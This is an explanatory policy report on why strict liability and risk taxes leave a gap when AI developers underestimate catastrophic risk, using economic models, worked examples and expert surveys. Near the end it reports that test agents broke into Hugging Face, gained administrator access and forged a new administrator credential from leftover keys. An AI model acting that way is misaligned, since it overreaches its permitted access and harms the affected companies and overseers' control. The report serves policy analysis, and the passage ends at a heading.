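# Why liability and risk taxes underperform when AI developers underestimate risk

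## What are liability and risk taxes supposed to do?

Liability and risk taxes are two ways of making a company pay for harm it may do to other people. Liability is the legal duty to compensate victims after harm occurs. A risk tax is a charge on a risky activity that the company owes whether or not harm follows. Economists recommend both mainly because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. In AI policy, the company is usually the developer, which trains a system and decides whether to release it.

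The harm that matters here is harm to people who had no part in the activity causing it, when neither compensation nor any price makes up for it. Economists call this a negative externality, and a plainer name is "external harm." *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) begins with a mundane case. An electric utility has to plan for the demand it expects from the data centers that run AI systems. If the data centers use less power than forecast, the utility may, with its regulator's approval, recover the cost from its other customers, so a household can end up paying more without using more. Ohio's utilities commission responded with a tariff that moves part of the cost back to the companies whose plans created it. Large data centers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

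Other external harms may or may not happen, and are harder to attribute to anyone. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. Whoever wins, the people on that campus had no say in how OpenAI built its product. At the extreme, Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the possible external harms of AI.

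Expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size in money, is the useful measure when the harm may never occur. A 1% chance of a $1 million loss is an expected harm of $10,000. A developer that will never pay for the loss has no financial reason to count that $10,000, so it will tend to take risks that it would refuse if the loss were its own.

The English economist Arthur Pigou described the general problem in 1920, using factory smoke as one example. The factory's owner doesn't pay for the harm the smoke does to people nearby, so the factory produces too much smoke. In suitable cases, Pigou proposed a tax to make the owner pay for that harm. Ideally, the tax rate equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

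Legal scholars applied the same idea to accident law half a century later. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, traces the economic analysis to two of them, Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, writing in 1970 and 1972, and credits the first proofs to the economist John Brown in 1973. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has done much of the work since. Lawyers had tended to think of damages as money for victims. The economists studied how the prospect of paying damages affects people's behavior before any accident, and they came to see this effect as the better justification for liability, since ordinary insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, an encyclopedia entry, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives, which is hard to justify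 unless liability also prevents harm.

### Strict liability, negligence and the risk tax

Liability comes in two basic forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, which is the usual rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

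The best-known test of how much care the law requires comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021) recounts how Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the expected harm, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the injury. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the expected harm. If an AI system does damage although its developer ran every test that a reasonable developer would have run, the developer owes nothing under negligence but must pay under strict liability.

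Unlike liability, a risk tax charges the developer in advance for the expected harm. In an example from Shavell's 2005 survey, a factory releases a pollutant that has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The factory owes a $10,000 tax on the release whether or not harm occurs. Few of the charges now under discussion for AI companies work this way. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, but the amount owed doesn't depend on the chance that a system running in a data center will hurt someone.

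All of these instruments affect two separate decisions. The care decision is how much to spend on making a given project safer, for instance through longer testing or tighter security. The go-ahead decision is whether to train or release a system at all, and at what scale. Shavell calls these the "level of care" and the "level of activity". For a driver, they are how carefully to drive and how many miles; for a firm, the level of activity is the scale of its output. Training a frontier model is a larger, less divisible step than driving another mile, but the same logic applies.

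The distinction matters because an instrument can correct one decision without correcting the other. A firm that takes all the care the negligence rule requires pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when deciding how much to produce and produces too much. The excess is more serious when the expected harm remaining after proper care is larger. Shavell notes in the encyclopedia entry that the same problem affects any conduct that courts would struggle to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. Strict liability avoids the problem because the firm also pays for the remaining accidents.

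### The standard result

The central claim of the theory fits into one formula. Let *x* be the money a developer spends on safety, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm the accident would do, in money. More spending makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to everyone, developer and outsiders together, is

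*x + p(x)h*

that is, safety spending plus expected harm. The socially best level of care is whatever makes this sum smallest. In practice that means spending more for as long as another dollar removes more than a dollar of expected harm, and then stopping. (Zero risk is not the goal. The last sliver of risk may cost more to remove than it is worth.)

The developer wants to minimize its safety spending plus the payments it expects to make, while society wants to minimize safety spending plus expected harm. The standard result is that if expected payments equal expected harm at every level of care, the level that is cheapest for the developer is also the best for society. Nobody has to appeal to the developer's conscience or tell it which precautions to take.

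Strict liability meets the condition because the developer pays *h* with probability *p(x)*. A risk tax meets it because the developer pays *p(x)h* for certain, provided that the tax falls when the developer takes more care. A flat charge per system would not reward the developer for making that system safer. Negligence leads to the same level of care if courts set the required care exactly at the best level. A developer that falls short is then exposed to the full cost of any accident, while one that complies pays only for its precautions, so complying is cheaper. But courts have to work out the best level of care and find out how much care the developer took, whereas under strict liability they only have to measure the harm.

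Whether to go ahead with a project at all depends on a similar comparison. A project is worth doing if its benefit exceeds the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains. Under strict liability or an accurate risk tax, the developer bears both costs and so makes the same comparison.

The result depends on several assumptions. The developer must be able to pay what it may owe. Enforcement must be certain, so that every victim with a claim sues and wins, or the tax office collects every dollar due. The simple version also assumes that courts measure harm accurately and that the developer is risk-neutral, treating a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a sure loss of $10,000. Finally, the developer must have correct beliefs, meaning that the probability it acts on (the developer's estimate) must match the best estimate that all available evidence supports (the reference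 estimate).

The rest of this report examines the assumption that developers' beliefs about risk are correct. The assumption is easy to miss because the formula uses a single *p(x)* for both the real danger and the developer's estimate of it. Franzoni, an economist at the University of Bologna, points out that traditional analysis of accident law treats these probabilities as objective facts known to all parties, including the court. Franzoni instead studies reasonable disagreement, where the injurer and victim hold different beliefs that the evidence allows and neither has to be mistaken. Saying that a developer's estimate is too low is a stronger claim, and it requires comparing that estimate with the reference estimate.

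### Shavell's comparison of taxes and liability

A tax and strict liability can both produce the right level of care. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) compares the two, and the choice between them depends on what the state has to know and on whether victims sue.

A tax equal to expected harm requires the state to estimate that harm in advance. For an oil tanker, the estimate depends on hull strength and how much fishing and tourism a spill would damage, among other things. Shavell assumes that no tax office could keep track of all this for every ship, so the tax depends only on how much oil a ship carries. The best such tax charges everyone the average expected harm per unit of oil. Owners of safer-than-average ships then pay too much tax and carry too little oil, and the reverse is true for more dangerous ships.

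Liability doesn't require such a forecast, because the state waits for a spill, measures the damage and bills the owner. An owner whose ship is twice as dangerous expects to pay twice as much, even if no official has rated the ship. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of icy sidewalks, where measuring the harm from a fall is arguably easier than estimating the danger in advance.

Liability is weakened because victims do not always sue. They may be unable to trace a harm to its source, or the harm may be too small to justify a lawsuit. An owner who expects to avoid paying for some of the harm will carry too much oil. The tax avoids this problem because it does not depend on a lawsuit. In Shavell's model, liability therefore does better than the tax only if the chance of a suit is above some threshold. The tax does better if injurers pose nearly the same danger, because an average charge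 is then close to right for each of them.

A second version of the model adds precautions, such as training the crew, hiring a pilot boat to accompany the tanker into port, or installing sonar. The tankers are all alike and the tax again depends only on the amount of oil, so owners save no tax by taking precautions and take none. They ship the right quantity of oil given how dangerous their ships are, but the ships are too dangerous. Liability does induce precautions, though too few if some victims never sue. The best policy in this version is full liability plus a tax that covers only the expected harm for which victims don't sue. If victims sue after seven harms in ten, the tax should equal three tenths of the expected harm that remains after owners take the precautions that liability induces.

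Shavell conjectures that taxes suit pollution of the atmosphere or of large bodies of water, where a ton from one source does about as much harm as a ton from another and victims can rarely prove whose pollution harmed them. For most other accidents, such as oil spills and crane mishaps, liability probably works better. A companion article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, uses the same reasoning to help explain why governments rely heavily on liability and use corrective taxes mainly against pollution. Administrative cost also matters, because liability creates expenses only when harm occurs, whereas a tax office has to assess every taxpayer.

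AI has features of both groups. Two systems trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and much depends on precautions inside the company that a tax office would struggle to verify. On Shavell's reasoning, those features favor liability. Others favor a tax. Some AI harms will be hard to trace, and a developer may contest its responsibility even when the product involved is known, as OpenAI's response to the Florida suit shows.

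Shavell sees an advantage in liability because the state need not estimate expected harm. The owner still must, however, when deciding how much oil to carry and whether to hire the pilot boat before any spill has happened. The model assumes that the injurer's estimate is always right. This is a fair approximation for tankers and cranes, since operators know their equipment and accidents are common enough to learn from. But Shavell has long allowed that either the state or the injurer may know more. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists differences in knowledge between public authorities and private parties among the four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation.

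When a technology is new and the harm is rare, the injurer may have little evidence of how likely the harm is. Franzoni cites a RAND Corporation study, which estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive billions of miles, possibly over hundreds of years, to demonstrate their reliability as measured by deaths and injuries. Manufacturers have to decide how safe to make the cars before that evidence exists. Under strict liability, an injurer bases such decisions on its own estimate of the probability of harm, so a developer that underestimates that probability will spend too little on care even if it is certain to pay for all the damage.

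## Why does full liability leave a gap when the developer's estimate is too low?

The damage from a low estimate depends on what the developer has misjudged. Some developers will spend far too little on safety. Others can badly misjudge the danger and still spend the right amount on safety, but their mistake is starting a project they should have rejected.

### The developer's calculation

The standard formula uses a single probability of harm. Here *p(x)* is the reference estimate and *q(x)* is the developer's own, and both fall as the level of care *x* rises. Care costs *c(x)*, and the harm is *H* in money. The best level of care, which makes *c(x) + p(x)H* smallest, is where

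*c′(x) = −p′(x)H*

The prime marks stand for rates of change. The left side is the cost of a little more care, and the right side is the expected harm it prevents.

Under full strict liability, the developer minimizes *c(x) + q(x)H* instead and stops where

*c′(x) = −q′(x)H*

Franzoni derives this condition for an injurer and a victim who reasonably disagree about the risk. They agree on the size of the harm and the cost of precautions, both are risk-neutral, and neither can manipulate the other's beliefs. Since the injurer's choice depends only on the injurer's own beliefs, the same condition applies when those beliefs are wrong.

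The reference estimate *p(x)* does not appear in the developer's condition. If the developer underestimates the danger, it will pay damages more often than it expects, but it won't take more care.

The decision to go ahead with a project depends on how high the developer's estimate is. Suppose the project is worth *B*, both to the developer and to society. It should go ahead if *B* is greater than *c(x) + p(x)H*, but the developer will go ahead if *B* is greater than *c(x) + q(x)H*. The decision about how much care to take depends instead on how steeply the estimate falls as care increases, because that determines how much another precaution seems to be worth.

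At any level of care, the developer overlooks expected harm of *(p(x) − q(x))H*, even though it will have to pay if the harm occurs. This remaining gap, which economists call the residual wedge, is the part of expected harm that still doesn't influence a decision once a policy is in place.

### A trillion-dollar example

The example below shows how large the gap can be. It uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not a forecast. Dollar amounts are in billions.

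In this example, an AI project could cause one trillion dollars of harm, written as 1,000 because amounts are in billions of dollars. Before any spending on safety, the probability of that harm is 5% by the reference estimate and 1% by the developer's. Each billion dollars spent on safety divides the remaining risk by *e* (about 2.72), which removes about 63% of it. If *x* is the amount spent on safety, the cost is *c(x) = x*, the reference probability is *p(x) = 0.05e⁻ˣ* and the developer's estimate is *q(x) = 0.01e⁻ˣ*. The developer can pay the full trillion dollars and is certain that it would have to if the harm occurred. Few companies could pay that much, but the assumption excludes the other weaknesses of liability from the calculation.

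The best amount to spend is 3.91, the natural logarithm of 50. That lowers the probability of harm to 0.1% and expected harm from 50 to 1, for a total cost of 4.91. Beyond that point, another dollar spent on safety would remove less than a dollar of expected harm.

The developer follows the same rule but starts from an expected harm of 10. It spends 2.30, believes this has reduced the probability to 0.1%, and expects a total cost of 3.30. By the reference estimate, the probability is still 0.5%, expected harm is 5, and the total cost is 7.30. The developer takes only 1 of that 5 into account, which leaves a gap of 4. When it stops spending, the next dollar of safety would still reduce expected harm by about five dollars.

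Liability still achieves about 95% of the possible reduction in total cost. Without it, a developer that considered only its own costs would spend nothing, and expected harm would be 50. The best possible policy would lower the total cost from 50 to 4.91, a gain of 45.09. Liability lowers it to 7.30, a gain of 42.70.

Underestimating the risk fivefold does so little damage because the first dollars spent on safety reduce expected harm the most. The first 2.30 of spending cuts expected harm from 50 to 5, and even a developer that puts the starting risk at 1% finds all of it worthwhile. The further 1.61 that the developer doesn't spend would cut expected harm only from 5 to 1.

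Larger errors have a different result. The table shows the same example with lower developer estimates and the reference estimate held at 5%.

| Developer's estimate before any care | Safety spending | Expected harm left, by the reference estimate | Total cost | Share of possible gain secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.91 | 1 | 4.91 | 100% |
| 2.5% | 3.22 | 2 | 5.22 | 99% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 5 | 7.30 | 95% |
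| 0.5% | 1.61 | 10 | 11.61 | 85% |
| 0.25% | 0.92 | 20 | 20.92 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

A developer that puts the starting risk at 0.1% thinks expected harm is already down to 1, so it spends nothing. For estimates above 0.1%, underestimating the risk by a factor of *k* leads to poor care that adds *k − 1 − ln k* to the total cost, or 2.39 for *k* = 5. This loss is tiny for small errors and grows almost in proportion to the error for large ones.

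The same formula applies when a developer overestimates the risk, but the loss is smaller. If the developer believed the starting risk was 25%, five times too high, it would spend 5.52 on safety. That wastes 0.81, about a third of the loss from the fivefold underestimate. The loss from overspending is the extra money spent minus the small benefit of the extra precautions. Underspending loses more because it leaves expected harm that cheap precautions would have removed.

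Poor care can also turn a good project into a bad one. Suppose the project is worth 6 and would produce a net gain of 1.09 with the best precautions. The developer expects a gain of 2.70 and goes ahead, but with the precautions it actually takes, the expected result is a net loss of 1.30. If the project were worth only 4, it would not be worth doing even with the best precautions, but the developer would still go ahead because it expects a total cost of 3.30.

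### A project that no precaution makes safer

Suppose a different project is worth 20 and carries a risk that no precaution reduces. The harm is again 1,000, with a probability of 5% by the reference estimate and 1% by the developer's. Expected harm is 50, so the project should not go ahead. But the developer estimates it at 10, expects a net gain of 10, and proceeds.

The developer would have proceeded without liability too, so the prospect of paying damages did not change its decision, and society bears an expected net loss of 30. If the harm occurs, the victims will be entitled to a trillion dollars and, in this example, will receive it.

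The developer again underestimates the risk by a factor of five. In the first example, it could make up for most of the error by taking the precautions that looked worthwhile even at 1%. Here it can only decide whether to go ahead, and it decides wrongly. Liability still stops projects worth less than 10, and projects worth more than 50 should go ahead anyway. The error matters when a project is worth between 10 and 50, because the developer goes ahead when it shouldn't. The net loss is small if the project is worth 49, and almost 40 if it is worth just over 10.

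Real projects will usually fall between the two examples. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so more depends on the decision to publish.

### Optimism about the risk and optimism about precautions

Franzoni distinguishes two kinds of optimism. An injurer is "risk-optimistic" if it thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, whatever level of care it takes. It is "precaution-optimistic" if it always thinks precautions reduce the probability of harm by more than the victim thinks they do. Both definitions also work with the reference estimate in place of the victim's belief.

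Optimism about precautions in this sense makes an injurer more careful, because each extra test seems to remove enough risk to be worth paying for. The developer in the running example is optimistic about the risk but pessimistic about precautions. It estimates the danger at a fifth of its true level, so it thinks each precaution removes only a fifth as much danger as it really does, and it therefore takes too little care.

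One of Franzoni's diagrams shows two parties who agree on how much precautions help but disagree on how likely the harm is. For example, suppose the 5% starting risk has two sources. The first contributes one percentage point, which safety spending reduces at the same rate as before, and the second contributes four, which spending cannot reduce. The developer knows only about the first source. It spends 2.30 on safety, which is the right amount because more spending would not reduce the risk it missed.

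The developer goes ahead with a project it should reject. It expects a total cost of 3.30, but the true figure is 43.30. If the project is worth 20, the developer proceeds because it expects to gain 16.70, when the true expected result is a net loss of 23.30. An inspector who checked only the safety budget would find nothing wrong with it.

A developer can spend too much on safety and still underestimate the risk. Suppose this developer believes that the starting risk is 2% and that precautions can reduce all of it, which is optimistic in both of Franzoni's senses. It spends 3.00 on safety instead of 2.30, and it still goes ahead with the project worth 20 because it expects a total cost of only 4.00. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a company takes the danger seriously enough, since the company may be overestimating how much its precautions reduce the risk.

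A developer can also make the opposite mistake. In the original example, precautions can reduce the whole 5% risk. A fatalistic developer agrees that the starting risk is 5% but thinks that nothing can be done about four points of it. It chooses to spend 2.30, as the optimist did, because both think there is only one point of risk to reduce. It then expects a total cost of 43.30 and cancels a project worth 20, when with proper care the cost would have been 4.91. A developer can therefore take too little care without underestimating the overall risk, and measures that only raise its estimate of that risk may not help.

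Franzoni also considers a case in which the parties disagree about how much care makes an activity safe, and the victim thinks it takes more than the injurer does. Suppose that a developer accepts the 5% figure but believes that the first 1 spent on safety will eliminate the risk. It spends 1 and stops, which leaves an expected harm of 18.4 by the reference estimate. The developer has great confidence in its first precautions but expects nothing from any others, so it is not precaution-optimistic in Franzoni's sense, which requires more faith in precautions at every level of care.

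(Franzoni's main interest is in which liability rule suits which kind of disagreement, and the model supports damages above the harm done when the injurer is the more optimistic party.)

### What makes the gap small or large

In the running example, liability works well largely because precautions are cheap and effective. Suppose instead that each unit spent on safety removes only about 10% of the remaining risk. The best policy would be to spend 16.09 on safety, for a total cost of 26.09. But by the developer's estimate, even the first unit of safety spending saves no more than it costs, so the developer spends nothing and the total cost stays at 50. Liability now secures none of the possible gain, down from 95%, even though the developer's error is the same.

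It also helps that the developer can buy safety a little at a time. Many real precautions, such as a year's delay or a separate secure facility, are all-or-nothing. Suppose one such measure costs 20 and eliminates the risk, removing an expected harm of 50. The developer thinks it would remove only 10, so it refuses. If the measure had cost 8, the developer would have bought it, and its error would have done no harm. With all-or-nothing precautions, as with the go-ahead decision, a wrong estimate may cause no loss or a large one, depending on whether the estimated benefit is above or below the price.

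For the same reason, a small correction to the estimate can matter far more in some cases than in others. When the developer can adjust its spending gradually, raising its estimate from 1% to 1.5% makes it somewhat more careful. For the project worth 20 with no available precautions, the same correction changes nothing, because the developer still expects a harm of only 15. Once its estimate passes 2%, it drops the project, and society avoids an expected harm of 30.

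Underestimating the size of the harm has much the same effect as underestimating its probability, because the developer bases its decisions on the product of the two. A developer that is right about the 5% but expects damages of 200 instead of 1,000 will make the same choices as the one in the running example. A court may later measure the harm perfectly, but by then the developer has already made those choices.

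When the harm is rare, experience corrects such errors only slowly. After taking its precautions, the developer in the running example puts the probability of disaster at 0.1%, while the reference estimate is 0.5%. The chance of completing ten such projects without a disaster is 99% if the developer is right and 95% if the reference estimate is right. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence about which estimate is correct. A disaster would settle the question, but it would cost a trillion dollars.

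### What economists have proved about optimistic injurers

The calculations so far take the developer's error as given. A small literature in law and economics covers how liability affects people who are naturally optimistic. Parisi and Luppi (2009), in *Beyond Liability*, start from the finding that people think bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others. As a result, people take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they have accurate statistics.

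Parisi and Luppi credit part of the argument to the legal scholar Eric Posner in *Más allá de la Responsabilidad*, the Spanish translation of that article. In *Probability Errors* (2003), Posner argued that overly optimistic people take too little care and so cause more accidents. Such a person may think the accident won't happen, or that a small precaution will reduce its probability to zero. The developer that stopped after spending 1 held the second belief.

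Parisi and Luppi assume that an optimist sees a lower probability of an accident at every level of care and also thinks that each additional precaution reduces that probability by less. Only the second belief lowers care. The assumption fits the developer in the running example, but not the one that overlooked four points of unpreventable risk and still took the right amount of care. Their conclusion therefore holds for one common form of optimism, but not for every estimate that is too low.

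The legal scholar Joshua Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007) studies a different problem, in which the injurer has an estimate of the risk but does not fully trust it, and so gives some extra weight to the best and worst possible outcomes. "Unilateral" means that the victims can do nothing to prevent the accident or limit the damage. An optimistic injurer gives more of that extra weight to the best outcome. The less it trusts its estimate, the less care it generally takes, and strict liability no longer reliably leads to the best level of care. A pessimistic injurer generally takes more care the less it trusts its estimate. Franzoni likewise notes that people who lack confidence in their estimates may give too much weight to unlikely harms. Uncertainty about a new technology is therefore not enough to predict too little care, because its effect depends on whether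 the developer is optimistic or pessimistic.

Most of Parisi and Luppi's analysis concerns accidents that both sides can help to prevent. Their example is a driver and a pedestrian who are equally optimistic. Each knows how optimistic people are on average but doesn't notice their own bias. Ideally, each would have a care level of 0.045 and an activity level (driving or walking) of 0.35, in the article's units. Under strict liability, the driver's activity rises to 0.52. The pedestrian, who expects full compensation for any injury, takes no care and walks almost three times the ideal amount.

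The example is less helpful on the driver's care. Parisi and Luppi conclude that the optimistic driver takes too little care, yet their figure under strict liability is 0.0625, above the ideal of 0.045. This is probably because the pedestrian has stopped being careful, which makes the driver's precautions more valuable. The example does not include an unbiased driver facing the same careless pedestrian, so it cannot isolate the effect of optimism. Parisi and Luppi say that a general proof would need a formal model.

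Luppi and Parisi (2013) model two biases in their working paper *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors* (tortfeasors are people who wrongfully harm others). The "better-than-average effect" distorts people's view of the risk, and the "blind spot bias" keeps them from fully correcting the distortion. Luppi and Parisi (2016) confirm in the published version that optimism leads to inadequate precautions and often undermines the incentives that liability should create.

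They also conclude that the best response to optimism may often be to "forgive" it. In the driver and pedestrian example, this means that under a negligence rule courts excuse a driver who took as much care as an average, somewhat optimistic person would have taken. Pedestrians then know that they may have to bear their own losses, so their care rises from zero to 0.048, while the driver's falls from 0.0625 to 0.039. Under strict liability, forgiveness makes no difference, because the driver pays however much care they took.

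The argument depends on victims being able to protect themselves, as a pedestrian can by waiting for a car to stop before crossing. Most people who might be harmed by a catastrophic AI failure have no comparable precaution, and many will never have dealt with the company that built the system. Teitelbaum's assumption that victims can do nothing is closer to the truth for these harms, so releasing the developer from liability would remove its reason to be careful without leading anyone else to take useful precautions.

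The blind spot bias is more relevant to AI developers, because it suggests that better numbers alone may not change an optimistic developer's mind. Parisi and Luppi cite an experiment by the psychologist Neil Weinstein and colleagues on radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. The researchers told homeowners that 73% of the houses in their community had high levels. On average, the homeowners estimated a 54% chance that their own house did. The information raised their estimates of their own risk, but it raised their estimates of their neighbors' risk more.

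Parisi and Luppi treat a person's belief after receiving such information as a weighted average of the old, biased estimate and the accurate one. In the running example, a developer that gave equal weight to its own 1% and the reference estimate of 5% would end up at 3%. It would then spend 3.40 on safety, for a total cost of 5.07, only 0.16 above the lowest possible. It would also turn down the project worth 20 that no precaution makes safer, because it would now put the expected harm at 30. If it gave the reference estimate only a fifth of the weight, its new estimate would be 1.8%, and it would still go ahead with that project.

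## Do AI developers underestimate the risk?

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. A developer's own estimate is also hard to observe, because it may differ from what its executives say in public. Any evidence that developers underestimate the risk therefore has to be indirect.

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that a developer underestimates the risk. Its estimate might be far below the pooled judgment of informed people who have no stake in the project. Its systems might repeatedly prove more dangerous than it expected. Or it might behave in a way that makes sense only if it thinks the risk is low. None of these would be conclusive, since outsiders can be wrong, good forecasters are sometimes surprised, and a company may knowingly accept a risk to other people.

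### What outsiders estimate

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this once assuming that the world carries on as usual and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce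 the risks.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI skills such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. It was 21% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

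By these estimates, sensible precautions remove less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, whereas the developer in the running example removed nine tenths of its risk by spending 2.30. If the experts are right, AI is closer to the project whose risk precautions barely reduce, where underestimating the risk does the most damage. The comparison is loose because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, and the experts may have imagined quite different ones.

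Saeri and colleagues also list reasons why the probabilities may be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than such forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Each expert also rated their own specialty, where their concern may be greatest. Adding the 24 probabilities together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The experts did not estimate that chance.

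The experts' estimates are also hard to compare with a developer's, because the experts were judging AI as a whole and a developer is judging only its own project. Suppose that twenty equally dangerous and independent projects together create a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. Each one then carries a risk of about 1.2%, so a developer that put its own risk at 1% would be nearly right, even though its estimate is far below the experts' figure.

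Other surveys define disaster differently and get very different numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08% and 2% if it is slow. The survey also covered a much smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave that a 62% chance, and the general public gave it 35%. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate prediction, gave it 70%, higher than the experts.

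Outsiders also disagree with one another, sometimes widely. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. If a developer answered 1%, the concerned group would think it was underestimating the risk, while the skeptical group would think it was overestimating it.

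Even within a single survey, there is no obvious way to combine the answers into one estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For a harm of $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $50 billion using the median and $162 billion using the mean.

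### Do people at AI companies give lower estimates?

Surveys have so far found little difference between the views of people who work at AI companies and those of other experts, which is some evidence that working at one doesn't make people complacent. But most of these comparisons are about something other than catastrophe.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared forecasts of growth, employment and inequality from employees of AI companies, economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The forecasts varied more within these groups than between them, but the study did not include forecasts of harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between industry professionals and other experts in their forecasts of AI progress. If developers underestimate the danger, it is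 probably not because they have unusual views about how fast the technology will improve.

A survey that did ask about catastrophe gives weak evidence of complacency in industry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the 0.3 difference between industry and academia could easily be chance. Those 18 also didn't necessarily work at the companies building the most powerful systems. And they were slightly less inclined than academics to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, or that safety work wastes time.

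Field found a clearer link between concern and knowledge, with the least concerned respondents also being the least familiar with basic ideas from AI safety research. This fits the view that some experts underestimate the danger because they have never studied it, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

The largest of these surveys suggests that researchers may be optimistic about AI because they expect more benefit from it, not because they see less risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, most of them at universities, in mid-2024. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll. Yet researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.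 They differed much more about the benefits. Over a third of the public doubted that AI would have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. In the running example, researchers may go ahead because they value the project highly rather than because they think harm is unlikely.

Evidence from interviews is similarly mixed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that academics tend to be skeptical of dramatic scenarios, while staff at leading AI companies regularly discuss AI that improves itself. Some staff said that "deep believers" leave academia to join the companies. These people may expect AI to become very powerful, but that could make them more worried about it or more eager to build it.

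None of these surveys asked the people who decide whether to release a system how likely that system is to cause a catastrophe.

### Surprises and revised estimates

The clearest recent surprise came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so it could measure how well its models could carry them out. In its first statement, OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it was sharing early findings partly to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of."

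According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI attributed the behavior to the models' attempts to complete the tests. If the company saw warning signs and carried on, it may have given them too little weight. That is easier to say in hindsight, because companies see many warning signs that lead to nothing.

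At least one rival publicly changed its position. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had thought that earlier proposals to slow down made little sense. But in September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, both because progress had sped up since the summer and because of the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt in the incident and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

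People whose risk estimates are right on average will still raise them after an incident, and should lower them a little in each month without one, so raising an estimate after bad news does not prove that the old one was careless. Bias shows up only as a persistent drift in one direction. To detect it, someone has to write the probabilities down in advance and then count the incidents that didn't happen as well as those that did.

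With such a record, near misses could be very informative. Suppose the reference estimate puts a project's chance of a certain kind of near miss at 5%, and the developer puts it at 1%. After one such near miss, an observer who had found both figures equally plausible should favor the higher one by five to one. By contrast, ten projects without a disaster barely distinguished the two estimates in the running example.

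### Why optimism would be expected

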